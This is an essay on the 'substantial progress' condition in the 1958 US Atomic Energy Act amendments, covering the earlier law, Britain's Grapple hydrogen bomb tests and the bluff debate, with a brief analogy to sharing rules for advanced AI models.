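# The "substantial progress" condition in the 1958 Atomic Energy Act amendments, and whether such a rule could govern AI transfers

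## What American law kept secret before 1958, and what there is to share

In July 1958 the United States changed its Atomic Energy Act so that it could tell another country how to design nuclear weapons. Congress required that the country had already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain, which had tested its own bombs since 1952, met the condition at once, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange such information. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, but American officials told France that this was not enough.

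The substantial progress condition was an odd secrecy rule, since it let the United States share nuclear secrets only with a country that had already worked out many of them. Over the previous twelve years, Congress had first barred sharing with every ally, then gradually allowed it with some. Whether a similar rule could govern transfers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on what this one did, and explaining that requires some background on the weapons and the earlier law.

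### Fission, fusion and yield

A fission bomb, the type used in 1945, gets its energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split other nuclei, and this chain reaction ends in about a millionth of a second. Very few materials can sustain it. The usual ones are plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium, and uranium enriched in the isotope 235, a lighter form that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Producing either takes large plants and years of work, and most governments that wanted a bomb have found it harder to get the material than to design the weapon.

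A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses fusion, the joining of hydrogen nuclei. Fusion needs extreme heat and pressure, which a fission explosion supplies, so a country has to master fission first.

A weapon's yield is the energy it releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million tons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The first full-scale American hydrogen device, tested in November 1952, had a yield of about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times as much.

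### From partnership to the McMahon Act

The United States built the first bombs with British and Canadian help. President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the terms for the project, which the British code-named Tube Alloys, at Quebec on August 19, 1943. They wrote in the opening lines of the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) that pooling the two countries' people and resources would speed the work, and that duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste scarce resources. Canada joined the supervising body, the Combined Policy Committee, as Churchill told the Canadian prime minister in a letter that day (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943).

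The exchange had limits even in wartime. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's special assistant for atomic energy, later described them to a colleague in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Scientists of the two countries had a full exchange with those "engaged in the same sections of the field", but the countries shared knowledge of how to design, build and run the big plants only by special arrangement. A scientist's access to other people's work already depended partly on his own work.

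Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan unless both sides ended it. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with the Canadian prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation". The arrangement collapsed within months. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted that they should help put such reactors in a country so exposed in any future war. They also argued that a new agreement would have to go on the public register of the United Nations, where it might upset the ongoing talks on international control of the atom. Attlee protested that Britain had given up its own wartime projects for the common effort and was now entitled to American help. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science,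 and that nobody had told him it included plant designs. Attlee also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less readily on matters that would benefit Britain.

Congress settled the argument that summer without having seen the Quebec Agreement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, dealt mostly with domestic arrangements. It put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which both houses oversaw the Commission. While the bill was before Congress, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and members learned that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed on secrets from the wartime project. They made the section on information stricter. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such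 Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement.

The toughened section created a legal category, Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material to make power, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish (text reprinted in Udell 1976, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*). Unlike ordinary secrets, which an official has to classify, Restricted Data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Congress also forbade the Commission to supply fissionable material to any foreign government, and made it a crime for anyone to take part, even indirectly, in producing such material abroad. It ruled out any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who disclosed Restricted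 Data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

### What allies could learn under the 1946 Act

In December 1953 James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council (the president's committee on defense and foreign policy), circulated a policy paper whose recommendations Eisenhower approved. According to the paper, *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1953), Britain and Canada could receive American information on non-atomic weapons up to Top Secret, including research and development. On atomic energy, they had a list of nine topics agreed in January 1948. Six were still active, including health and safety, isotopes and low-power reactors. The rules excluded anything directly and primarily related to weapons, as well as the basic metallurgy of plutonium. The restrictions on atomic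 information therefore did not come from a general distrust of Britain, which was seeing nearly everything else.

Uranium ore was also a major reason for the 1948 deal. Under a 1946 interim arrangement, the United States and Britain had split new uranium equally, and stocks built up in Britain while the American program ran short. The United States reopened talks in late 1947 largely to get that uranium, and according to Arneson it consistently received most of the ore from then on.

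Congress first relaxed the restrictions in October 1951, after the Commission found that it could not legally discuss the processing of uranium feed materials with Canada. An amendment allowed exchanges on that subject, on reactors and on the production of fissionable material, but not on the design or fabrication of weapons. Each exchange required a unanimous vote of the commissioners, a written finding by the president after hearing from the National Security Council, and thirty days' notice to the Joint Committee. Two years later the Commission had undertaken just two exchanges, one with each of the wartime partners, Britain and Canada.

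The other members of NATO, the Western military alliance founded in 1949, got much less. American officers gave allied commanders a planning figure for the number of weapons available to defend Europe and told them that a "nominal" bomb yielded 20 kilotons. Lay's paper called the 20-kiloton figure unrealistic, because yields in the real stockpile ranged from small to very large. The Commission could not move a fact from Restricted Data into the ordinary system for military secrets, which officials could share with allies. It could only declassify the fact, which released it to enemies as well as allies.

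The paper recommended telling allies more, partly to "inspire them to act with the United States in crises" and so leave Washington freer to use the weapons. But it also assumed that much of what allies learned would leak to the Soviet Union, so it proposed sharing what they needed for war planning while continuing to withhold information on design and manufacture.

### The 1954 Act

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles took that position to the Joint Committee in June 1954. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Secrets Exchange*, he testified that the limits on telling allies about weapons had become "a real handicap". Congress replaced the 1946 law that August.

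The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) kept nearly the same definition of Restricted Data, adding "design" to manufacture and use. Section 144 listed what an ally could receive. Civil exchanges could include Restricted Data on reactors, ore refining, the production of nuclear material, health and safety, and industrial uses. Military exchanges could include what the ally needed to draw up defense plans, to train people to use atomic weapons and defend against them, and to judge what an enemy could do. An ally's air force could learn a bomb's size, weight and shape so that its aircraft could carry it, and its yield so that planners could choose targets. It could not learn what was inside the bomb, or even an external detail if the Commission and the Defense Department thought that detail would reveal important information about the design or fabrication of the nuclear components.

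All of this required an agreement for cooperation under section 123, as did later sharing. The proposed text went to the president with the other country's guarantees that it would keep to the agreed security standards, pass nothing on, and put no transferred material to military use. The president had to find in writing that the agreement will "promote and will not constitute an unreasonable risk to the common defense and ...". The agreement then went before the Joint Committee for thirty days while Congress was in session.

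Congress required allies that wanted the military information to be making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security". This test concerned what a country did for the alliance, so a country with no weapons program could pass it. Australia passed, and in 1957 Eisenhower authorized the Defense Department to communicate Restricted Data to it under such an agreement. Britain could pass too, but section 144 withheld American weapon designs from every country, including an ally that had already built bombs.

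### The end of 1957

The case for that ban depended on an American lead that was shrinking. The Soviet Union had tested a fission bomb in 1949 and a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton in 1955. On October 4, 1957, it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket built to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Keeping weapon designs from Britain looked harder to defend once the Soviet Union had developed its own.

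Three weeks later Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met in Washington. In their *Declaration of Common Purpose* (American Presidency Project, 1957), Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Act so that scientists and engineers of Britain, the United States "and other friendly countries" could work closely together. The next paragraph said that governments should prevent the "indiscriminate spreading of the capacity to produce" nuclear weapons. The two aims are hard to achieve together if every friendly country gets help. Helping only a country that already has the capacity is one way to achieve both, though the declaration did not propose it.

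Dulles had a different test in mind. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), which the advocacy group ICAAD has put online, he told the Council on December 12, 1957, that the United States would announce at the coming NATO meeting that it was going to amend the Act. It would seek authority to exchange information with its NATO allies if it knew that the Soviets already had that information. Under this test, what an ally could see would have depended on Soviet progress rather than the ally's own.

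The NATO meeting that opened in Paris on December 16 was the first that heads of government had attended since the alliance began, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States offered to stockpile nuclear warheads in Europe under American control, according to a radio bulletin from that day in Past Daily's *President Eisenhower and NATO* (2022). The allies accepted. NATO's *Declaration* announced stocks of warheads and medium-range missiles for the alliance's commander in Europe and gave the Soviet missile program as a reason. In his State of the Union address on January 9, 1958, Eisenhower asked Congress to let the country share technical information with its friends without "handcuffs of our own making", as quoted in Time's *The Presidency State of the Union*.

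### What a leader can share

By then four different things were on offer or under discussion, and the law treated each of them differently.

Information is knowledge of how to design, build or use a weapon. A country that shares it cannot take it back, and the recipient can pass it on without losing it. At the end of 1957 an ally could receive information about the use and effects of American weapons but none about their design.

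Nuclear material is physical, expensive and easy to count. A supplier can stop sending it, but material already sent may by then be inside a bomb. The 1954 Act allowed transfers to other countries only for peaceful purposes.

Weapon parts fall between information and nuclear material, because an engineer can learn from a part by studying it, and some parts contain no nuclear material. The Act gave nobody the power to transfer weapon parts to an ally.

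In Paris, the allies accepted finished weapons that would stay in American custody. American units would guard warheads on European soil, and allied forces would train to deliver them. Under this arrangement, the host country gains some protection but learns almost nothing about how the weapon works, and it cannot fire the weapon unless the United States agrees. The form of a transfer matters so much because, as Lay's paper had already noted, controls over material and equipment were easier to devise, and more dependable, than controls over information and ideas.

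Advanced AI has rough counterparts to most of these. Training methods, meaning the choice of data, algorithms and settings for a training run, correspond to weapon design information. Chips, the specialized processors that train and run models, resemble nuclear material because they are expensive and countable, and few factories can make the best ones. Handing over a model's weights, the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well, is closest to giving away a finished weapon, which the 1954 Act forbade. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and can make more copies for almost nothing. With hosted access, the customer uses the model over a network while its owner keeps the weights and can monitor the use or cut it off, much as American units kept the warheads in Europe. Weapon parts have no close counterpart. The comparison is also loose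 because a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, has many ordinary civilian uses and a warhead has none.

A leader can adopt a threshold rule for any of these things, sharing it only with recipients whose own capability has passed a set level. If the level is high, only near-peers qualify, meaning countries or developers whose capability is already close to the leader's. The United States adopted such a rule for weapon design in 1958. It is a rare case with decades of consequences on record, so it can help show what happens when a leader shares only with near-peers, and what everyone else then has a reason to do.

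## What the 1958 amendment said and what "substantial progress" meant

Eisenhower signed Public Law 85-479 on July 2, 1958. It rewrote the parts of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act on military cooperation and left most of the Act unchanged. What an ally could get depended on which section covered its request, and only some sections contained the substantial progress condition.

### The tests for weapon design data

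Weapon design came under a new section, 144c(1), which let the president authorize the Atomic Energy Commission, with the Defense Department's help, to exchange Restricted Data about atomic weapons with another country. An ally had to meet every condition to qualify, and even then it had no right to the data, because Congress had only permitted the president to share it.

One condition was that the data be "necessary to improve" the ally's own ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons. A country cannot improve an ability it lacks, so these words alone nearly excluded allies with no weapons program. Read strictly, "necessary" also ruled out data for results the ally could get from its own research, but a loose reading allowed almost any American design, since almost any would help a foreign laboratory.

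The ally also had to have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", which the next part of this section takes up.

The amendment also kept the alliance test from 1954, which required the ally to be making substantial and material contributions to mutual defense under an "international arrangement". The Act limited that term to treaties in force, such as NATO's founding treaty, and agreements that Congress had approved. It excluded agreements for cooperation, so two governments could not sign an atomic agreement and then cite it as the alliance that justified the sharing.

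These two conditions use different tenses. The president could share only "while" the ally was contributing, so a country that left the alliance lost its eligibility. The progress condition required that a country "has made" progress, so one that had done so would still qualify if its weapons program later declined.

The president also had to make the same finding on security and risk as under the 1954 Act. Congress defined "common defense and security" as the common defense and security of the United States, which specifies only whose security counts.

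Finally, the two governments needed an agreement for cooperation, which Congress could block. Under the 1954 Act, such an agreement only had to wait thirty days before the Joint Committee. The new section 123d required agreements on military sharing to wait sixty days while Congress was in session. An agreement could then take effect unless both houses passed a concurrent resolution saying that Congress did not favor it. The president could not veto such a resolution. For the rest of the 85th Congress, which ended in January 1959, the wait was thirty days, which let the agreement that Washington was about to sign with London take effect sooner.

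Under section 144c(1), the Commission could "exchange" weapon data. For military reactors Congress wrote "communicate or exchange", and for training data only "communicate". The difference suggests that Congress expected a partner in weapon design to contribute something of its own, although Congress did not specify how much.

Section 144c still reads as it did in 1958. The U.S. Code's *International cooperation*, the current version of section 144, contains one later power to share. Congress added it in 1994 for purposes such as verifying treaties and accounting for nuclear material, and it does not require "substantial progress".

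### The committee's definition

Congress did not define "substantial progress" in the Act. The Joint Committee explained it in its report on the bill, House Report 1849. The committee's executive director, James Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, later referred readers to page 12 of that report for the meaning of the phrase. (JCAE is the committee's abbreviation.)

The committee intended "substantial progress" to mean that a country could make a variety of atomic weapons on its own and had built and run the necessary facilities: weapons research and development laboratories, manufacturing plants, and a testing station, with trained people to operate each. This was considerably more than a theoretical knowledge of weapon design or the testing of a limited number of weapons.

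The committee wanted a country to have a weapons industry that could keep producing several designs. A country can explode a bomb long before it has such an industry. A first test proves only that one design worked once, perhaps in a device that scientists assembled by hand from most of the country's plutonium. Britain had a weapons industry of this kind by 1958, but France's first test in 1960 did not show that France had one.

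The committee's standard fits the aim of not creating nuclear powers. A country with laboratories, factories and a test site will have a nuclear arsenal whatever the United States does, so American data can improve the arsenal or lower its cost but cannot create it. Such a country also has results of its own to trade. Neither is true of a country with one successful test. It may still give up or run out of money, and American designs could determine whether it builds an arsenal.

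Read literally, the words "on its own" also mean that a country could not reach the threshold by counting weapons it had made with another country's help. So the United States could not help an ally reach the threshold through some other channel and then declare it eligible.

The committee did not say how many tests were enough or how many types of weapon made a variety, and it did not require a hydrogen bomb. Some of its criteria were also hard for outsiders to check. Distant instruments can detect a test, but judging a weapons factory requires good intelligence or the applicant's cooperation, and an applicant has an incentive to overstate its progress.

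### Parts, material, reactors and training

Section 91c covered physical transfers, and under it the president could authorize the Commission or the Defense Department to sell, lease or lend certain items to an ally. The requirements on alliance contributions, risk and congressional review applied too, and the president had to make his finding for each transfer arrangement as well as for the cooperation as a whole. The table gives the further conditions for each type of military request.

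| What the ally asks for | Section | Substantial progress needed? | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design data | 144c(1) | Yes | Must be necessary to improve the ally's weapons |
| Data on military reactors | 144c(2) | No | None |
| Data for planning, training, judging enemies and fitting weapons to allied aircraft or missiles | 144b | No | Only what these purposes need |
| Nonnuclear parts of weapons | 91c(1) | Yes | For training and readiness |
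| Other nonnuclear parts of weapon systems | 91c(1) | No | For training and readiness; must not add significantly to the ally's ability to make weapons |
| Military reactors, and material for them | 91c(2) and (3) | No | None |
| Nuclear material for weapons | 91c(4) | Yes | Must be necessary to improve the ally's weapons |
| Complete weapons or their nuclear parts | None | No ally can qualify | |

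The two entries for nonnuclear parts depend on the Act's definition of an atomic weapon, which excludes whatever carries the weapon if the carrier is separable. A bomb's casing and explosive charges are therefore parts of the weapon, while a missile's airframe is part of only the larger weapon system. An ally with no bomb program could buy secret components of the missile but not the inside of the warhead, even with the nuclear core removed.

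Under the new law, even Britain could not receive complete weapons or nuclear parts, but it could receive plutonium or enriched uranium and make the parts. A lump of plutonium and a finished core differ much less physically than in what a country has to know to use them, and the progress condition was supposed to ensure that the recipient already had that knowledge.

Section 144b gives countries below the threshold the broadest access. According to the U.S. Code's notes on the amendment, in 1958 Congress removed the 1954 ban on data that would reveal the design of a weapon's nuclear components, and added "including design information" to the list of what an ally could receive. It also added a new purpose, the development of "compatible delivery systems", which covers work such as fitting an American bomb to an allied aircraft. NATO as an organization could receive this data, whereas only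 a single country could receive weapon design data under 144c. An ally with no weapons program could therefore lawfully learn some facts about warhead design, provided that its pilots, planners or aircraft engineers needed them. Congress was relying on the purpose of the request, even though the same facts would be just as useful for other purposes.

The rule for military reactors was looser still. Before 1958, section 144a let the Commission share data on "reactor development" with allies for civil purposes. In 1958 Congress narrowed that to "civilian reactor development" and put military reactors, chiefly those that drive submarines, under a separate clause that did not require substantial progress. This was probably because an ally would learn little about building a warhead from a submarine's reactor.

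Naval reactors of the American type run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. Congress had to lift the 1954 guarantee against military use for allies receiving weapons material, but it did so for everything transferred under section 91c, including submarine fuel. For a country with submarines and no bomb, the protection against diverting the fuel to weapons came from the president's finding and from whatever promises American negotiators wrote into its agreement.

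### Who put the condition in

In January 1958 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent Congress the administration's proposals, which became H.R. 10348 in the House and S. 3164 in the Senate. The Joint Committee held hearings and then, instead of amending those bills, wrote its own, S. 3912 and H.R. 12716. The committee's reports, collected in US Congress' *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958), call each of them "an original committee bill". H.R. 12716 became law.

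Congress almost certainly added the substantial progress condition. The best contemporary account is in the Federation of American Scientists' *High Court Grants Dayton Passport*, a newsletter of July 11, 1958, that takes its title from an unrelated court case. The Federation, founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, called "substantial progress" the key phrase in the bill and described the final version as more restrictive than the original. Its executive committee had objected on June 23 that the administration's bill could allow nuclear weapons to spread to an increasing number of countries. That objection would make little sense if the administration had already limited weapon sharing to countries with substantial programs of their own.

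The Federation argued that the stalemate between the United States and the Soviet Union became more precarious with each country that acquired atomic weapons. It treated Britain as a special case and accepted sharing with the British as a reasonable, limited aim.

Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a member of the Joint Committee, shared these misgivings. He put the Federation's statement into the Congressional Record on the day he introduced his own amendments, which Congress later accepted. The committee's bill had applied the progress condition to weapon data and weapons material. Anderson extended it to the nonnuclear parts of weapons, to prevent what he called a "do-it-yourself" atomic bomb kit. A country that bought a complete set of nonnuclear parts would have had a working American design and needed only to supply the core. It would also have learned from the parts much of the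 information that section 144c(1) withheld from it.

In a 1960 statement that Ramey quotes, Anderson recalled that officials had also assured the committee "time after time" that the amended law would not let complete weapons or their nuclear components go to a foreign country or leave the custody of American forces. Committee members had repeated that assurance to Congress when they defended the bill.

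On the Senate floor, the sponsors were clearer than the text, saying that only Britain would qualify for the time being. According to the Federation of American Scientists, other senators objected that without a better definition, a later administration might apply the condition loosely. The sixty-day wait helped to answer this objection, and the Federation credited it with winning the votes of several legislators who otherwise opposed the bill. The Federation concluded that the bill was hardly a giveaway and that, under the sponsors' interpretation, sharing might not extend beyond Britain for some time.

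The administration went along with the tighter bill. When the House passed it by roll call, a yea vote supported the president's position, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

### Dulles's alternative

Half a year earlier, Dulles had put to the National Security Council a test based on what the Soviets already knew. But if the information was not of very great significance, the United States would seek to share it even without being sure that the Soviets had it.

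Dulles's test was whether the Soviet Union already knew a secret, while the committee's was how far the receiving country's own weapons program had advanced. If West Germany, which had no weapons program, had asked in 1958 for the design of a simple fission bomb of the 1945 type, Dulles's test would have favored the request because the Soviet Union had been testing fission bombs for nine years. The substantial progress condition would have ruled it out. If Britain had asked for a refinement that Soviet designers had not yet found, Dulles's test would have blocked the request, but the 1958 law would have allowed it.

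Dulles's rule was attractive because a leak to Moscow would do no harm and the rule treated all the NATO allies alike. But it offered no protection against new nuclear powers, since a design the Soviets already know is just as useful to a country building its first bomb. It would also have been awkward to run. American officials would have had to know what Soviet scientists knew, and each item they released would have shown the allies, and through leaks the Soviets, how good American intelligence was.

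A president could weigh what the Soviets knew when deciding whether a disclosure carried an unreasonable risk, although Congress did not write this into the amendment as a test.

### One ally, three requests

Norvia is an imaginary NATO member in early 1959. It hosts American air bases and keeps several divisions under NATO command. It has tested two fission bombs of a single type, both built by hand in its one weapons laboratory, and has one reactor making plutonium. It asks Washington for a warhead design, data on submarine reactors, and training for its air crews to deliver American bombs in wartime.

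Norvia's request for the warhead design falls under section 144c(1). Norvia contributes to the alliance, and an American design would certainly improve its weapons. But Norvia has not made substantial progress by the committee's definition, because it has run only two tests, has only one type of weapon, and has no factory. The president therefore cannot approve the request, even if he favors it.

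The submarine request falls under section 144c(2), which sets no condition on Norvia's progress with nuclear weapons. If the president finds that sharing would promote American security without unreasonable risk, the two governments can write an agreement. If it reaches Congress on March 2 and both houses take a ten-day recess at Easter, the sixty-day waiting period ends on May 11 instead of May 1, because the recess does not count. The agreement can then take effect unless Congress has passed a resolution against it. Norvia could ask for a complete submarine reactor and its fuel under section 91c on the same terms. Because a country with a new bomb program would be asking for highly enriched uranium, a careful president would insist on a promise about its use, although Congress did not require one.

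Training falls under section 144b, and Norvia qualifies if the president makes the same finding and Congress does not object. The Defense Department can then teach Norvian crews how to arm and drop the bomb and what the explosion will do. It can also give Norvian engineers the facts, including design facts, that they need to fit the bomb to their aircraft. Norvia cannot have a practice bomb that contains real nonnuclear parts of the weapon, because Anderson's amendment applies the progress condition to those parts. The bomb rack and the cockpit controls belong to the weapon system but are not part of the weapon, so Norvia can have them if they will not add significantly to its ability to make bombs.

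If Norvia came back some years later with a weapons factory, a permanent test site and three types of bomb in production, it would have a strong claim to the warhead design. It would still have to show that it needed the particular data it requested, and the president could still refuse.

### What Congress left to judgment

Norvia was an easy case because it fell so far short. With five types of test device and a half-finished factory, it might or might not have qualified, depending on how officials in Washington interpreted "substantial". Much of the other wording was equally open to interpretation. Officials had to decide what was "necessary", which contributions to an alliance were "material", when a part added "significantly" to an ally's ability, and how much risk was "unreasonable".

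The president decided whether a country had made substantial progress, and Congress created no independent body to assess a foreign weapons program. Presidents have since delegated much of the decision. By executive order, their authority under sections 144b and 144c now rests with the secretaries of defense and energy, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

The committee's definition appeared in a report, so it carried less legal weight than the text of the Act. Its force was mostly political. If an administration ignored it, the committee had sixty days in which it could ask both houses to block the agreement. Ramey called respecting the committee's definition "keeping faith" with Congress, and by 1960 he thought the Defense Department was doing it badly. Officials had told the 1958 hearings that the nuclear components of American warheads in Europe would stay in American custody, separate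 from the aircraft or missiles meant to carry them. The Air Force had since mounted warheads on British-operated missiles under a system in which each country held a key. The committee learned of this officially only when it asked.

House members pointed out in the 1958 debate that, under the sixty-day review, they would have to vote on agreements whose details were secret. The Joint Committee promised to review every proposed agreement closely and to report to both houses as fully as security allowed, so most members would be relying on the judgment of a few colleagues. Congress reviewed the agreements but not each disclosure made under them. Ramey also wondered whether the agreements for stockpiling warheads with NATO allies were bypassing the review altogether.

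## How Britain met the condition and what it received

Britain's case was easy for American officials to judge. By the summer of 1958 it had been testing atomic weapons for nearly six years, and its latest test was a hydrogen bomb of about 3 megatons. But the first tests in Operation Grapple, its hydrogen bomb program, fell well short of what ministers told the public, and some historians have accused Harold Macmillan's government of bluffing to secure the exchange.

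### The fission program

Britain exploded its first atomic device on October 3, 1952, in the Monte Bello Islands off Western Australia, with a yield of 25 kilotons. William Penney, who directed the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston in southern England, and several of his team had worked on the American bomb during the war, so they knew roughly how to build one. They lacked plutonium, so the government built reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, to make it.

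The Royal Air Force received its first bomb, Blue Danube, in November 1953. The bomb was too big for the force's only jet bomber at the time, so squadrons could not use it until larger aircraft entered service in 1956. Aldermaston worked on a second bomb, Red Beard, with a similar yield and about a fifth of the weight. Britain also had a uranium enrichment plant at Capenhurst, and test grounds in Australia where it had exploded twelve devices by October 1957.

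So Britain had the laboratories, factories, test site and variety of weapons that the Joint Committee's definition called for, even without counting hydrogen bombs. Only the words "on its own" could have caused trouble, because Britain's designers had learned much of their trade in the United States. After 1946, though, they had worked almost without American help. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove's *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* (London Review of Books, 1992) lists two exceptions: the governments shared intelligence about the Soviet tests of 1953, and the Americans let Britain collect air samples during their own hydrogen bomb tests in 1954.

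### Operation Grapple

Winston Churchill's cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, mainly to preserve Britain's standing as a world power and its influence over how the Americans might use theirs. Nobody at Aldermaston knew how to make one. The scientists also had to hurry, because the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing limits on testing, and Britain would have found it politically difficult to keep testing alone. In June 1956 Anthony Eden, Churchill's successor, told the House of Commons that the coming tests would be "in the megaton range", which gave the public a standard to judge them by.

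The nine Grapple tests took place in the Pacific, at Malden Island and Christmas Island. The table lists them alongside the legal steps in Washington.

| Date | Event | Yield | Kind of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 15, 1957 | Grapple 1 | 300 kilotons | Hydrogen bomb, well below its expected yield |
| May 31, 1957 | Grapple 2 | 720 kilotons or slightly more | Large fission bomb |
| June 19, 1957 | Grapple 3 | 200 kilotons | Hydrogen bomb, well below its expected yield |
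| November 8, 1957 | Grapple X | 1.8 megatons | Hydrogen bomb |
| April 28, 1958 | Grapple Y | About 3 megatons | Hydrogen bomb |
| July 2, 1958 | Eisenhower signs the amendment | | |
| July 3, 1958 | The two governments sign the Mutual Defence Agreement | | |
| August 4, 1958 | The agreement takes effect | | |
| August 22, 1958 | Grapple Z, first shot | 24 kilotons | Fission bomb |
| September 2, 1958 | Grapple Z, second shot | 1.2 megatons | Hydrogen bomb |
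| September 11, 1958 | Grapple Z, third shot | 800 kilotons | Hydrogen bomb |
| September 23, 1958 | Grapple Z, fourth shot | 25 kilotons | Fission bomb |

The scientists had expected the first shot to yield about a megaton, but it fell short. They modified the design for the third shot, which yielded even less. The second shot had the highest yield of the three, but it was a very large fission bomb that used a great deal of expensive material. It was meant as a fallback in case the hydrogen designs failed.

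Aldermaston reworked the hydrogen bomb over the summer. Grapple X gave nearly twice the predicted yield and damaged buildings about 20 nautical miles away on Christmas Island. Grapple Y's yield was close to the prediction, which suggested that the designers now understood what they were building.

All five of these shots came before the law. The four Grapple Z shots came after the agreement took effect, so they cannot have helped Britain qualify, but they did affect what it received. British scientists expected the Americans to share more if Britain had more to offer, and they used Grapple Z partly to gather results they could trade. A testing moratorium began on October 31, 1958, and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again.

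### Was it a bluff?

On June 1, 1957, the *Manchester Guardian* led with the news that Britain had carried out a second hydrogen bomb test, bigger than the first, in the middle of the Pacific the day before. Dombey and Grove reasoned that the reporters on the observation ship must have written their stories in advance, from an official briefing. They argued that the device was a large fission bomb, that none of the four Grapple tests of 1957 was of a true hydrogen bomb, and that the tests had as much to do with impressing the United States as with building a weapon.

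Dombey and Grove wrote before the government released the yields in 1993, and the figures support part of their argument. The second shot was a fission bomb, and the first and third yielded far less than a megaton. But those two did work as hydrogen bombs, though weakly, and Grapple X, which Dombey and Grove had taken for another fission shot, was a real hydrogen bomb.

Geoffrey Chapman of King's College London later traced the false claim through the archives in *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, published by RUSI, a London defense institute. The first estimate to reach London after the May 15 test was half a megaton. Macmillan wrote to Penney the next day to congratulate him on a successful megaton weapon test, and on May 17 Aubrey Jones, the minister of supply, told reporters that the result was "in the megaton range". By May 20 London knew the yield was closer to 0.3 megatons. Jones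 advised on May 21 that there could be "no question of our going back in public" on what he had said. The same day Macmillan told the Commons that national security prevented him from discussing the precise yield.

Chapman concludes that the claim began as a premature celebration, not a planned deception. But from May 21 ministers knew that the public had a false figure and chose not to correct it. Officials gave the yields the highest security classification that summer to avoid embarrassment.

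The bluff theory also holds only if the Americans believed the claim, and the evidence that they did is poor. Two American observers watched the first shot in May 1957, and a United States Air Force team monitored the series from a nearby island. One of the observers, the weapons scientist Herbert York, told Dombey and Grove that he had estimated the yield at less than half a megaton from the apparent size of the fireball, so he knew then that Britain had fallen short.

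Historians of the British program have made the same objection. Lorna Arnold, in her 2001 history *Britain and the H-Bomb*, wrote that a bluff "had never been seriously contemplated", since the British had regularly helped the Americans take measurements at British tests. The blog McCabism (2017) quotes her in reply to a *New Scientist* article claiming that the fission shot had misled Congress. The journalist Brian Cathcart, in *A myth exploded*, summarized similar findings by John Baylis of the University of Wales that American experts had made their own estimates of the yields and were still impressed by Britain's progress. By this account, the government misled the British public and perhaps the Russians, rather than the Americans.

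A weaker version of the theory is more plausible. Most members of Congress never saw secret yield estimates, and some may have believed newspaper reports in 1957 that Britain had a hydrogen bomb. But by the time they voted in June 1958, Britain did have one, because the Grapple X and Grapple Y tests had both succeeded.

Macmillan did manage what Congress learned about another matter, the reactor fire at Windscale on October 10, 1957. He feared that a full account would make British nuclear expertise look poor just as he was asking for American secrets, so he had spare copies of the official report destroyed and the printers' type broken up.

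### What persuaded Washington

Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower on the day of the Windscale fire, six days after Sputnik, to propose that the two countries pool their resources. Eisenhower promised on October 25 to seek the amendment, two weeks before the Grapple X test. Britain's best result at that point was a 720-kiloton fission bomb, and American experts knew it, so a successful British hydrogen bomb cannot have been the reason for the promise.

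Eisenhower had other reasons. He had disliked the McMahon Act for years, and Sputnik had made the public more willing to change it. He also needed British territory, because the new American intermediate-range missiles could reach the Soviet Union from England but not from the United States. Since March 1957 the two governments had been discussing a plan to station the missiles in England, under which the Royal Air Force would eventually operate 60 Thor missiles with American warheads. American bombers already flew from British bases. In June 1958, as the amendment was going through Congress, Macmillan and Eisenhower concluded the Murphy-Dean agreement. *A matter of joint decision*, a study of the agreement's origins, describes it as setting out how the two governments would consult before anyone used the American nuclear weapons based in Britain or carried by British forces.

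The administration was also thinking of countries without nuclear weapons. When Eisenhower met congressional leaders on December 3, 1957, he asked for more freedom to cooperate with all the NATO allies. Britain's fission weapons alone would have met even the Joint Committee's narrower test.

Grapple probably mattered more for how much Britain learned. Soon after the October talks, British and American weapon scientists met in Albuquerque, New Mexico. American law still forbade the Americans to discuss their own designs, so they listened while the British described theirs, and a general sat in to make sure the American physicists obeyed it. Attendees told Dombey and Grove that the Americans were polite but not very interested in the devices Britain had tested that summer. They took notice when the British presented a hydrogen bomb they had designed but not yet tested, which used the same basic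 method as the American bombs in a form that was new to the Americans. Dombey and Grove credit much of this to John Ward, a theoretical physicist who spent six months at Aldermaston in 1955 and said he had worked out the method there by himself.

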